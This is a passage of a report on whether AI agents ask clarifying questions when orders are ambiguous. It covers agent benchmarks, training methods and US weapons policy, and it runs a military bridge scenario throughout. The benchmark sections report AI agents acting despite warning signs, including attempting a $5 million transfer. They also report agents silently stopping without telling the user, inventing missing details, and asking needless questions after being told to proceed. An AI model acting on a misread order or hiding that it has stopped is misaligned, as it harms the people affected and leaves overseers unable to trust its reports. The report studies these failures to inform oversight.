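The researchers then gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. The passages mainly made the models more likely to call a question clear, apparently because having relevant material made it look answerable, and did not help them recognise ambiguity.

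At the bridge, drone video and position reports would show an agent where the truck is and when it will arrive, but not whether the commander allows force. If sensor data affects models as the Wikipedia passages did, an agent with this data would be less likely to ask whether force is allowed. The study did not test sensor data, so this is only a plausible risk. One precaution would be to have the agent list its questions about an order before it sees the data.

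The models also noticed some kinds of ambiguity more than others. People often said a question was ambiguous because its scope was unclear. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent or a single battle. Models gave that reason much less often, and more often pointed to a name that could refer to several people or things. An agent with the same tendency might ask which bridge the commander meant, but not how far from it to stop traffic.

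### Acting when they should hold back

An agent that misreads a request can take an action it cannot undo, rather than just give a wrong answer as a chatbot would. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that involved working tools, such as booking and payment systems. In one version of each task, the agent had everything it needed. In the other, the researchers changed one thing, for example by removing a detail or adding a contradiction, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

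An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that acted at random would score at most 25% on average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%.

Most models were better at acting than at holding back. On average, they acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and held back in 59.1% of the cases where they should not have acted. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for holding back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that held back more reliably than it acted. A military buyer therefore cannot assume that an agent that completes more missions is also better at knowing when to stop.

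Models did worst on conflicting evidence, getting only 28% of those pairs right, and best when they lacked a tool for the job, at 67%. An agent may therefore be better at reporting that it has no drone available than at stopping when two intelligence reports disagree.

The models were also no more careful when a task involved an action, such as sending money, than when it only involved producing information. In cases where they should have held back, they refused or asked 63% of the time for actions and 62% of the time for information. If military agents behave the same way, an agent about to open fire would be no more likely to refuse or ask than one writing a summary.

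Some agents saw the problem and carried on. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only after work began, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the payment failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 17.8% of all cases that called for restraint, the agent held back without clearly refusing or asking. At the bridge, that could leave a commander believing that an agent was still guarding the road when it had stopped without saying so.

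Liu and colleagues counted a refusal and a question as equally good, so their results do not show how often agents asked. The difference matters to an army because an agent that asks may still complete the task after getting an answer, whereas a refusal ends it.

### Inventing the missing detail

An agent that neither asks about a missing detail nor refuses the task often makes the detail up. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) first had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for online services. Of the faulty instructions, 56% left out something essential, such as the time in "Set an alarm to wake me up." The researchers then introduced faults into 200 clear instructions and recorded the question an agent should ask about each.

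OpenAI's o3-mini never asked the expected question, and DeepSeek-R1 asked it at most 10% of the time. Both models reason at length before they reply, so more reasoning did not by itself lead to more questions.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to check whether a request was complete and correct before using any tool, and to ask for clarification if it was not. With this instruction, o3-mini asked the right question in 78% of the cases with a missing detail, and its share of correct tool calls rose from 16% to 54%. When a request had several possible meanings, GPT-4o asked the right question 80% of the time, up from 18%.

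The number of needless questions varied with the model and the software around it. In one set-up, GPT-4 asked between 0.16 and 0.36 needless questions per task, depending on the type of fault. Gemini 1.5, combined with a planning method that explores many possible sequences of actions, asked as many as nine.

Invented details could also hide omissions from a fixed order form, which catches them only when fields are left blank. If a language model turns the commander's spoken words into the form, it may fill in a level of force the commander never stated, and the system would accept the order as complete. Software should therefore mark which entries came from the commander and which from the model.

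### Giving the model a choice

Models ask much more readily when they have to choose between asking and answering. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models that choice at each step of 6,120 short conversations that all opened with an ambiguous request. On the first turn, eight of the ten chose correctly more than 70% of the time. The requests and most of the models differed from those in *Knowing but Not Showing*, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast with 5% suggests that an agent should have a separate step for deciding whether to ask.

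The conversations became harder when simulated users gave vague, contradictory or irrelevant replies. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, chose correctly 87% of the time on the first turn, 51% on the second and 21% on the third, because it tended to answer whether or not it had the information it needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89% to 64%, then rose to 80% on the third turn. A small model on a drone might therefore ask a good question but act even if the radio reply is garbled.

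Some models had the opposite problem and kept asking after the user had declined to say more or told them to get on with it. The benchmark counted answering as the right choice in these cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 14.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 35.6%. More questions would irritate someone who wanted a film recommendation. But a commander who says "just get on with it" has not said whether the agent may shoot, so the agent should continue only with actions that both readings of the order allow.

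Luo and colleagues built a system that breaks the decision into steps. It records which details are known, missing or contradictory, and estimates how cooperative the user is, before choosing what to do. In one test, this raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 57.9% to 88%, though the system ran the model five times for each decision.

### Asking about every ambiguity

If agents ask too little, a developer could tell them to ask whenever they detect an ambiguity. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, testing GPT-5.4 on ambiguous trivia questions, database requests and chart requests. A simulated user answered the model's questions and corrected its wrong assumptions for up to ten turns.

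The researchers also read 600 of the resulting conversations with the help of an AI coding tool, noted the model's recurring mistakes, and wrote more detailed instructions to prevent them. The table compares the two approaches with no guidance. A "clean" conversation contained no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

| Task | Instructions | Correct | Turns | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Clean conversations |
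|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | No guidance | 63.5% | 1.9 | 0.81 | 31.8% |
| Trivia | Ask about every ambiguity | 59.8% | 4.2 | 0.28 | 24.6% |
| Trivia | Detailed | 64.7% | 2.1 | 0.68 | 39.5% |
| Databases | No guidance | 66.2% | 1.8 | 0.89 | 36.0% |
| Databases | Ask about every ambiguity | 61.7% | 3.3 | 0.34 | 17.4% |
| Databases | Detailed | 68.7% | 2.0 | 0.68 | 44.8% |
| Charts | No guidance | 69.5% | 1.8 | 1.16 | 19.9% |
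| Charts | Ask about every ambiguity | 70.1% | 2.3 | 0.73 | 29.6% |
| Charts | Detailed | 69.3% | 2.1 | 0.93 | 32.0% |

Asking about every ambiguity made conversations longer in all three tasks. Accuracy fell by four or five points on the trivia and database tasks but rose slightly on the chart task. Many of the extra questions were useless. The model asked users to confirm things it had already worked out, reopened settled points in different words, or kept asking about smaller details of the same point. An agent that kept asking for details in this way after being told to "hold fire and report" might ask whether to report by voice or text, then how often, and then in what format.

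The simple instruction looks better when mistakes do serious harm. It cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds on trivia and by more than a third on charts. In this experiment, the user could correct a wrong assumption and let the model try again, so a bad guess did little more than add a turn, whereas a shot fired on a wrong assumption can't be undone. An army might reasonably use the simple instruction for orders about force, accepting the longer conversations, and use the detailed instructions for routine work.

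All the requests in this test were ambiguous, so the results do not show how often either set of instructions would make the model question a clear one.

### What deployed agents do

Records of ordinary use can show how often agents stop to ask, which laboratory tests cannot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A blog post about the study by the software company Cosmic puts the rates on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

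Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%). Claude itself categorized the sessions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

The pattern is encouraging, because harder tasks presumably raise more questions worth asking. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may prompt some of the stops. The study also did not count the unclear requests that the agent went ahead with, so a high rate of questions could mean good judgement or just a lot of unclear requests.

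An agent's own questions may matter more as people get used to working with it. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they were still paying attention.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers commonly refine language models by having raters compare possible replies, then training the model to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models not to ask clarifying questions. Raters see only the next reply, and a question looks incomplete beside a full answer. If someone asks about "football", raters may prefer a confident answer about one sport, even though many users would have meant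 another.

Wang and colleagues blame an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. A model trained to continue any text plausibly will tend to fill a gap with something plausible. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but neither paper isolates the cause.

Differences between developers suggest that training choices matter. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from the same companies and found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

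Training military agents could create the same bias. Suppose a developer scores an agent on completed missions in exercises where every order is clear. Asking never improves the agent's score, and any penalty for delay lowers it, so the agent learns not to ask.

### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues changed the comparison so that a question gets credit for the answer it leads to:

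1. The model produces several possible replies to a request, some of them answers and some of them questions.
2. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, respond to each question.
3. The model uses each response to give a final answer.
4. The reply that gets the most users the answer they wanted wins. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose ten commanders give the bridge order, seven meaning "turn traffic away" and three meaning "stop vehicles by force". An agent that acts on the first reading satisfies seven of them, while one that asks and then follows the reply correctly satisfies all ten, so training would favour asking. If all ten had meant the same thing, acting and asking would tie, and the agent would learn to act.

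In tests on trivia questions with three small models, the method improved the F1 score of the models' answers by 4% to 5% over standard training. It also made judgements about when to ask 3% more accurate. These gains are modest, and the method treats every misunderstanding as equally serious. A military version would have to give more weight to a wrongful shooting than to an unnecessary roadblock.

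### Rewarding the right question

Another approach rewards each step of a conversation. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, started with complete questions and had a language model remove important details or add false claims. A medical question might lose the patient's age and test results. The model also wrote a checklist of what it had changed. During training, a larger model played the user, revealed only what the smaller model asked for, and awarded points:

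| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the final turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about part of the checklist | +0.8 |
| Asks about the whole checklist at once | +1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the final turn | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the final turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the final turn | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the training made answers more accurate and conversations more efficient, including on subjects outside the training material. They also measured how often a model kept asking questions after it had everything it needed. Developers should check this whenever they reward a model for asking questions.

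The researchers set the point values by hand, and small choices can have unwanted effects. Suppose a request lacks three details. One question covering all of them earns 1.0, while three separate questions earn 0.8 each. If a developer added up the points, the model would score higher by spreading its questions over three messages (2.4 in total), which would burden a busy commander.

Under these values, an irrelevant question is less than half as bad as answering too early. That might suit medical questions, but an army would probably want a bigger difference for orders about force and a smaller one for routine work.

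### Learning when to stop asking

An agent also has to recognise when it knows enough to stop asking. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this using simulated conversations between doctors and patients. They looked for moments when one question and its answer sharply improved another model's chance of making the right diagnosis. They then copied each conversation up to that point and replaced the last question and answer with an unhelpful exchange. The small model was trained to stop asking in the original and continue in the altered version, using examples that included a written explanation of each decision.

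The near-identical pairs were meant to keep the model from learning a shortcut. A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. A military developer could build similar pairs for the bridge, in which the commander's last reply is either "hold fire and report", which tells the agent what to do, or "the convoy is ten minutes away", which leaves the order unclear.

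CaRT chose better stopping points than the untrained model or the one trained on ordinary examples. Its advantage shrank on skin conditions, which the training had not covered. The other two models did worse there than stopping after a fixed number of questions. An agent that has learned when to stop asking in one kind of operation may therefore need new training for another. When the researchers added a round of training with rewards, the conversations tended to get longer.

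### The Army's question-asking robot

The US Army has studied robots that ask questions since before the current generation of language models. *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (Gervits, Kadomatsu et al., 2021), written partly at the Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment in which 22 people controlled a virtual robot in a spacecraft and put away tools with invented names, such as "sonic optimizer". An experimenter playing the commander gave instructions and answered questions by text. Because the names meant nothing, participants had to ask which object the commander wanted, much as Lucan needed to ask which guns Raglan meant.

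People needed an average of 1.72 questions to settle each ambiguity, fewer than the three or so the researchers had expected. They mostly asked open questions like "What colour is it?", which can rule out more objects than "Is it red?" Tasks took about 42% longer when the commander named only the goal instead of spelling out each step.

The researchers then wrote a program that works out which properties distinguish the objects in a room and asks about the most informative one. In simulations of the same spacecraft, it needed 1.75 questions per instruction, about as many as the people did, while a program that chose its questions more or less at random needed 2.75. In randomly generated rooms where the objects differed in only three ways, the first program needed 1.80 questions and the second needed 5.09.

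An Army announcement carried by the defence information centre CSIAC, apparently about this work, described robots that ask soldiers clarifying questions in tactical environments. But the paper does not describe any participants as soldiers, and the program put its questions to a simulated partner that always knew the right answer. The experiment also dealt only with identifying objects, and a robot would still have to ask whether it may shoot at the object it has identified.

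### From civilian users to commanders

Civilian tests are good evidence of how military agents tend to behave, because the Pentagon already uses commercial language models. A model that invents a missing time for an alarm could also invent a missing grid reference. The tests also show that developers can use instructions and training to change how often a model asks for clarification.

Civilian studies with simulated users are poor evidence about how often a military agent would ask for clarification, or how much harm it would do by not asking. Simulated users reply at once and usually have a definite meaning in mind. A commander may be out of contact, may not have considered the situation the agent is asking about, or may lack the authority to decide. Mistakes are also easier to undo in civilian work. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' systems appeared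 to be irreversible.

Military developers may also change the models in ways that no civilian test covers. Suppressing a model's refusals, as FitzGerald and colleagues did, might make it less willing to ask for clarification.

Finally, most of these tests contain a far higher share of unclear requests than an army would expect among its orders. Suppose an agent asks about 80% of ambiguous orders and 10% of clear ones. If half the orders in a test are ambiguous, 89% of its questions are necessary. If only one order in twenty is ambiguous in the field, 30% of the same agent's questions are necessary, and its commander may conclude they are not worth reading.

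## What do weapons rules require when a system cannot do what its commander intended?

If a US weapon cannot complete an attack as its commander intended, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires it to end the attack or get further input from its operator. This gives limited protection against unclear orders, because a weapon can misread an order without triggering the requirement. The directive also doesn't cover most of the agents that armed forces now use.

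The directive sets design and testing requirements for two kinds of weapon, and the clause applies to both. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, although an article in Lawfare reports that many people, including some inside the Pentagon, believe it does.

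### How the clause changed

The clause first appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, contains a broader version.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the engagement, in line with what the commander and operator intend | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
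| What the weapon does if it cannot keep to them | Terminates, or seeks "additional human operator input" before continuing | Terminates, or obtains "additional operator input" before continuing |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons behave this way | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |

Suppose the commander at the bridge allows force only within 500 metres of the crossing, and an armed ground vehicle follows a truck beyond that distance. The 2012 clause would not apply if the vehicle was still within its time limit. Under the 2023 clause, the vehicle must break off or get its operator's input before continuing.

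The revision made the clause stricter by replacing "seek" with "obtain". A weapon that sent a question and got no reply would arguably have met the old requirement to seek input, but the new wording requires it to receive input before continuing. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, which may be a fair description of the directive as a whole.

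The 2023 clause also drops the word "human", but the directive defines an operator as a person. An AI agent therefore cannot satisfy the clause by consulting another AI agent.

The clause also avoids the incentive to stay quiet that came up in the bridge calculations, because the weapon has to stop whether or not it has asked. But the weapon still has to detect that it has a problem.

### Who checks that a weapon will stop or ask

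A new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before it enters formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that the design will make the weapon terminate the engagement or obtain operator input, as the clause requires.

A second review takes place before the weapon enters operational use, but its checklist does not repeat this item. Officials must confirm that tests have assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions and that operators get clear feedback on its status. A careful reviewer could use those items to demand proof that the weapon does stop or ask, but a less careful one could approve it based on the original design.

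This gap matters more for language models than for older software because replacing the model can change how often an agent asks for clarification, as Matsnev's results suggest. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval, but somebody has to judge whether a new model is that different. It also requires testing after later changes to confirm that "critical safety features" still work. A programme office could list asking for clarification as one of those features, but the directive does not require this.

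Many weapons are exempt from senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too heavy for people to handle alone. To be exempt, the supervised weapons must target equipment, such as incoming missiles. The 2023 text added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The clause still applies to exempt weapons, but no senior official has to check that they meet it.

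An army could argue that armed vehicles protecting a convoy from a truck bomb are exempt too. The argument would depend on whether a truck with a driver in it counts as equipment.

If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver covers only the review, so a weapon that cannot do what its commander intended must still stop or obtain input. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report these waivers to Congress, with the reason for each and how long it is likely to last.

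### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones. If such a weapon lost contact or had a poor connection, its design had to prevent it from attacking any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 directive omits this rule.

Much of the 2012 rule's effect survives in other provisions of the 2023 text. The text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when it loses contact therefore has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode unless another exemption applies. The 2012 rule also allowed exceptions, because officials could approve a noncompliant weapon after the same kind of review.

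Engineers could test the dropped requirement directly by cutting the link and checking that the drone did not attack anything new. The 2023 exemption depends instead on how designers *intend* the weapon to function. If an unintended fault makes a drone pick new targets after losing contact, the drone may have reached the field without senior review. Testing under the directive's general rules should catch the fault, since those rules list poor communications and jamming among the causes of failure, but they do not specifically require testers to check for this behaviour.

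### What the clause leaves open

The clause's main weakness as a rule for unclear orders is that it requires a weapon to stop or obtain input only when it is *unable* to complete an engagement within the intended limits. A weapon that has misunderstood its commander may still be able to complete the wrong engagement. If the agent at the bridge settles on Reading B (stop vehicles by force) and immediately fires on the truck close to the bridge, it has kept to every limit of time and place. The clause therefore does not apply, even if the commander only wanted traffic turned away.

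A more generous reading would cover an agent that does not know what its commander intends. Such an agent cannot be sure of acting consistently with that intent, so it is arguably "unable to do so" and must stop or ask. The 2023 wording allows this reading more easily than the 2012 wording, which clearly applied the commander's intentions only to the timeframe. But the 2023 sentence still deals mainly with time, area and similar constraints, and a contractor who built a weapon to respect those limits could reasonably claim to have met the requirement. Even under the generous reading, an agent that was confident but wrong about the intent would not stop or ask.

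The clause has other gaps:

- *When it starts.* The weapon needs input "before continuing the engagement", which suggests that an engagement is already under way. The directive does not define when one begins, so it is unclear whether the clause applies to an agent deciding whether to fire its first shot.
- *Whether to stop or ask.* The clause allows either. A manufacturer could comply by building a weapon that always terminates and never asks a question.
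- *How long to wait.* There is no deadline for an answer. The weapon may not continue without one, but the clause does not settle whether it should hold its position, keep tracking the target or go home.
- *Who answers.* The input comes from the operator, who may not know what the commander meant or have the authority to decide. The clause does not require anyone to pass the question up.

Other parts of the directive deal with misunderstandings more directly. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Firing on a truck that the commander wanted the agent to turn back would be an example. Designers must reduce the chance of failures that lead to such attacks. The causes of failure the directive lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.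 An ambiguous order could fall under any of these. A buyer who wants an agent to ask about unclear orders would therefore have a stronger case under the rules on failure than under the clause itself.

Those rules also limit how cautious a weapon should be. Under the 2023 definition of failure, minimising risk means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The 2012 definition did not include this passage. An agent that halted at every doubt would not meet the 2023 standard if it let a truck bomb reach the convoy, even though it would never fire on the wrong truck.

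The directive does not define an acceptable level, although the answer would determine how often an agent ought to ask.

### A tank formation that scatters

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) tests these definitions with a case in which a swarm of drones sets out to attack a formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter.

When the swarm takes off, it fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator may select a "specific target group", and one of the directive's examples is a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group.

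Suppose that, of eight tanks, two have driven out of the area where the commander allowed the attack, two have entered a village, and four are withdrawing across open ground. If the drones have tracked all eight continuously, they can still attack the group that the operator chose. If they lost sight of the tanks and are now looking for vehicles of the same model, they are selecting new targets by type, as an autonomous weapon does. The weapon's legal category may therefore change in flight, depending on how well the drones can follow a moving tank.

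The 2023 clause requires the swarm to give up on the two tanks that left the area or obtain its operator's input. It requires the same for the two in the village if the commander had made avoiding built-up areas a constraint.

The four tanks on open ground are within reach and inside every limit, so the clause does not require the swarm to ask about them, even though the order has become ambiguous. The commander may have wanted to destroy the tanks or only to break up their attack, and the attack has already been broken up. A useful question would be, "The formation has broken up and four tanks are withdrawing. Do you still want them attacked?"

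The commander could make the clause cover this case by adding a constraint beforehand, such as "attack only while the tanks are advancing". The clause works well when somebody has turned the intent into limits a machine can check, but as with the bridge order, that depends on foreseeing the problem.

### Most agents fall outside the directive

The 2023 directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover Army Cyber Command's network agents, even when they act without approval for each step, or the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil for office work. It probably does not cover Maven either, because Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them.

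The agent at the bridge directs unarmed surveillance drones and armed ground vehicles. The clause covers the vehicles, and perhaps the agent's own software while it controls them, but not the drones. If the agent misread an order and sent a drone to the wrong side of the river, the directive would not require it to stop or ask, even though the drone's pictures might then lead the agent to fire at the wrong truck.

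The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI require people to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. They do not require a system to ask for clarification, and an operator can switch off an agent only after noticing that it has gone wrong.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has proposed extending the directive to software that selects targets. This would close an important gap, because a person who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may be doing little of the selecting, and the software's mistakes can become the person's. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI recommends more targets and leaves less time to intervene.

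The directive's definitions give the proposal some support. The 2012 version defined target selection as *determining* that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds like a commander's decision. The 2023 version defines it as *identifying* a target for engagement, which fairly describes what targeting software does.

There are also good reasons to be cautious about extending the clause to software that produces a list. Such software does not carry out an engagement, so it has nothing to terminate, and the clause would need new wording. The new wording might require the program to withhold a recommendation, or mark it as doubtful, when the commander's criteria allow more than one reading. Deciding which software to include would also be hard, because a program that summarises intercepted messages can affect the choice of target as much as one that ranks buildings.

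Senior review would be slow for software that developers update every few weeks. And if the witnesses are right that approval alone does not give people control, a rule that mostly adds approvals will not help much.

The Pentagon could avoid some of these problems by requiring targeting software to meet the directive's testing requirements and flag uncertainty, while reserving senior review for weapons. That would address the software's most likely fault, a confident recommendation based on a misread instruction, without sending every update to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

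### The update that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, no updated text appears to be public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without releasing it. The 2023 clause is the latest public version, and it is not publicly known whether the update will keep, change or remove it.

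The memorandum could support a weaker or a stronger clause. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official in a hurry might see a requirement to stop and ask as one of those barriers. But it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. An agent that reports its doubts is easier to monitor and correct, but a monitoring screen and an off switch might satisfy the definition without any duty to ask.

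The updated directive must also ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the memorandum makes that chain, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how the military uses AI. Commanders who must answer for an agent's mistakes have a strong reason to want it to ask for clarification before it acts.

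Another provision bars companies from keeping the ability to disable or degrade a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This affects who should write the rules for when a system asks for clarification. If a commercial developer trained a model to halt at certain orders without telling the Pentagon, officials might treat the halt as interference, an objection they would not have if the Pentagon had specified the behaviour.

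A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive so quickly. The letter, from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), asked for information on safeguards if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. It put six questions to Hegseth and requested answers by 26 June. They covered:

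- how the new directive would prevent attacks on US troops, including attacks based on AI targeting recommendations
- whether adversaries might use accidents to turn allies against hosting US forces
- how the Pentagon would balance speed against the risk that an enemy could manipulate a weapon into hitting the wrong people
- what protects civilians in countries that host US forces
- whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory
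- which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm.

None of the questions was about the terminate-or-seek-input clause. The question about manipulation comes closest, because an operator whose weapon asks about a suspicious target may notice the trick. Gallego could usefully have asked whether the new version would still require a weapon to get an answer before continuing.

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour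 and near misses.

The power to intervene lets a person stop a weapon, while the clause makes the weapon stop itself or ask. An operator watching one vehicle might not need the clause, but an operator responsible for fifty probably would. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft requires human judgement without explaining what that judgement would look like, which has been a complaint about the directive too.

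If the records included cases in which a weapon misread an order and an operator caught the mistake, they would give the military some of the evidence about ambiguous orders that current tests lack. But the same bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, and the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

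A new organisation may also apply whatever rules emerge. The directive makes the military services responsible for the design, tactics and training of their autonomous weapons. Vincent reports that Hegseth wants the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", which the team setting it up was due to discuss with Congress by the end of December. If the command gets these authorities, it could decide much of what drones do when an order is unclear.

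### Rules outside the United States

Other major policies rely more on general human control than on a duty to ask. In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence said it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. If the limits are set in advance, the human involvement may be over before the agent meets the truck.

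NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They closely resemble the Pentagon's and call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Because they apply to AI in general, they cover the planning and cyber agents that Directive 3000.09 does not. But they are too broad for an engineer to determine from them when an agent should ask its commander a question.

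At the United Nations, government experts have been negotiating rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They also proposed limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation, with mechanisms for it to deactivate itself where appropriate. These limits resemble those in the 2023 American clause, but a weapon that deactivates itself would not have to request further instructions. The experts work by consensus, so any participating government can block stronger wording.

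The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended much stricter rules since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to ban the use of autonomous weapons to target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only within tight limits, such as using them only where there are no civilians and with enough human supervision for someone to intervene and switch them off in time.

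Under those rules, an army could not let the agent decide to fire on the truck, because the bridge is on a public road with civilian traffic. A person would have to make that decision, however clear the order was. The agent might still need to ask about the rest of the order, such as how far from the bridge it should turn drivers back.

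## What should the agent do when nobody can answer?

The terminate-or-seek-input clause forbids a weapon to continue an engagement without the input it needs, but doesn't specify what else it should do when nobody answers. Somebody has to choose the agent's fallback in advance. A good fallback depends on why no answer has come and how long the agent can wait.

### Late answers, broken links and silence

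Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story based partly on internal Navy documents, describes three communications problems the US Navy had while testing uncrewed boats in 2025. In April, controlling several boats and flying drones at once overloaded Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network. In the weeks before August, the connection kept dropping out during another series of tests. In August, a worldwide Starlink outage disconnected two dozen boats off the California coast and left them drifting for almost an hour.

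An overloaded link may still carry a question, but the answer can arrive after the situation has changed. Suppose the agent at the bridge asks whether to stop a truck by force. The truck turns round, a bus takes its place, and then the commander's "yes" arrives. The agent must not apply that answer to the bus. Each question therefore needs a number and a description of the vehicle, and the agent should discard any answer that no longer fits what it sees.

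If the link is intermittent, the agent can store its questions and send them when it reconnects. It should also ask early, because the connection may be gone by the time the truck has ignored a second warning.

With no link at all, asking achieves nothing until contact returns, and the agent cannot know when that will be.

The agent can't tell from silence alone whether the commander is busy or the radio is dead. It would help if the commander's device automatically confirmed that the question had arrived. If the agent receives that confirmation, waiting may be worthwhile, and if it doesn't, it should start preparing its fallback.

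### How much time is there to ask?

An agent has the least time to consult a human during a drone's final approach. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres of an attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If the link held, a pilot already watching the video could call off the attack in that time, but nobody could find a commander and explain the problem.

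Missile defence can leave a little more time to decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. In that time, someone at the screen can answer yes or no but can rarely consult a headquarters. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

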